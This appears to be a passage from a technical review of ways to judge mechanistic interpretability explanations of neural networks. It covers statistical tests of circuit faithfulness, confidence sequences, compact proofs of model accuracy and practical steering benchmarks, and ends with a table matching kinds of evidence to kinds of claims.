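The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of errors. When we set C to its mean in the four-neuron network, D was 2 too high at A = 1 and 2 too low at A = 2. If a higher D counts as a better score, the circuit scores higher than the full network on one input and lower on the other, so it would pass the test despite being wrong on both.

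In two more flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than most random circuits, so researchers need evidence that it is better. In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that its score wasn't due to chance, although the circuit failed all three of the stricter tests.

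The test of necessity was harder to interpret. For the indirect-object and later-year tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with values from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This didn't happen when the researchers set the activations to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit's quality.

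### How certain is a patching result?

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Amir Asiaee, addresses the narrower problem of estimating an average test score. The method requires researchers to state which kinds of inputs and interventions the average covers. Each test gets a score between 0 and 1, and the method calculates a range that should contain the true average.

If researchers decide in advance to run 1,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 on either side of the measured average. This guarantee no longer holds if they keep checking the result and stop once it looks good, because repeated checks give them more chances to be misled by luck.

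Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often researchers check the results. In the simplest version, the range after 1,000 tests extends about 0.095 on either side of the observed average. Another version, which gives narrower ranges when scores vary little, is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so researchers can rule out any value against which the gambler does so.

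Asiaee tested circuits with 3 to 13 heads on the indirect-object task. Restoring any of these circuits in a corrupted run recovered about 96% or 97% of the normal behaviour on average. The betting method needed 357 tests to show that the 13-head circuit's average recovery was at least 95%, and 840 to show the same for the 3-head circuit. Both results are statistically sound, but they don't show which circuit better describes the mechanism. Asiaee says the guarantee covers only the estimate of a chosen quantity, and doesn't claim that this quantity captures the right causal structure.

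The result also depends on which interventions researchers include. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Asiaee then replaced some of these neurons' values with values from another image. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of having its value replaced, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

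### Proofs about performance

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of small transformers to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers write a program called a verifier that calculates a guaranteed minimum from the model's weights and a proposed explanation.

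In the four-neuron network, for example, the path through B contributes 3A and C never lowers D, so D is at least 3A for every positive A. This proof requires no test inputs. The bound is exact at A = 1, but at A = 2 it is only 6, while D is 10. Adding C's equation to the explanation gives the exact value of D on every input.

If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, researchers could prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. This gives a perfect bound but requires no understanding of the model, and it quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues therefore consider both how tight a bound is and how much computation its proof takes. An explanation that captures real structure should allow a shorter proof without making the bound much looser.

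"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers with attention but no MLPs, trained to find the largest of several numbers. It reports preliminary evidence that greater understanding of a model made the proofs shorter, and that tighter bounds indicated more faithful explanations. Attempts to shorten one important part of the proof, which concerned what information the attention head copies, had little success. The proofs also didn't produce qualitatively new insights into the models.

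The main obstacle to proof was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The many small contributions that an explanation leaves out may largely cancel in practice, but a worst-case proof, like an adversarial ablation, may have to treat them as if they all added up in the same direction. Later computation in the network can make these errors larger. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of seeking worst-case guarantees, though researchers would then lose the certainty that makes proof attractive.

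A valid proof of a lower bound on a model's performance is stronger evidence about that performance than any number of sampled tests. However, several explanations might support the same bound. The proof is good evidence for an explanation only when the bound is close to the model's actual performance and the proof is much shorter than checking every input.

### Success on practical tasks

Some researchers think interpretability should be judged mainly by what it helps people do. Buck Shlegeris, as mentioned earlier, advises judging methods by their practical results. Joshi and colleagues attribute a more developed version of this position to Nanda and others (2025), who recommend choosing measurable tasks where success would indicate progress towards a larger goal. On this view, a method that helps people detect or correct bad behaviour is valuable even if nobody can show that it found the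 true mechanism.

Practical comparisons can reveal problems that internal scores miss. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language. Steering with a direction calculated from the model's average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a similar method that used sparse autoencoder features. The methods used different layers, so the features may not have caused the difference. Someone who only wants to control the language still has good reason to prefer the first method.

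Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task may not carry over to new inputs. They cite model edits that stopped working when researchers paraphrased the prompt, and classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features and failed on different kinds of data. They argue that researchers need to know which internal explanations the evidence rules out, because two methods can succeed on the same task for different reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

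This reply is right, but it applies to circuit explanations too. A circuit that passes every test on one dataset may fail on another, and a pragmatic researcher can include new inputs in the task. The two approaches differ more when researchers can't test the inputs that matter most, such as jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. They need another reason to expect success on those inputs, and a well-tested account of the mechanism can provide one.

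### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the type of claim. For a claim about a mechanistic role, for example, they count a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence and require tests of alternative pathways for stronger evidence. A similar approach suits the four claims that a diagram such as A → B → D can express. None of the standards above covers all four, so the minimum requirements below combine them. The last row also includes two tests described earlier, adversarial ablation and the search for rival circuits.

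| Claim | Least evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron affects another | An intervention on the first neuron that changes the second, with the input, the old and new values, and anything held fixed all stated | The effect may be absent on other inputs |
| The effect follows a particular path | Path patching that lets the change travel only along that path, with the result compared with the total effect | Other paths may matter more, or cancel this one |
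| The subgraph is sufficient for the behaviour | Accurate results on inputs that researchers did not use to find the circuit, with errors measured on each input, a stated ablation method, a margin of uncertainty and a comparison with random circuits | The full model may produce the behaviour differently |
| The subgraph is the computation the model uses, and its labels are right | The evidence in the rows above, plus matching intermediate values in the unmodified model, adversarial ablation of the rest, a search for rival circuits, and labels that correctly predict activations and the effects of interventions on new inputs | A rival that nobody has tested, or a different choice of units, may explain the model better |
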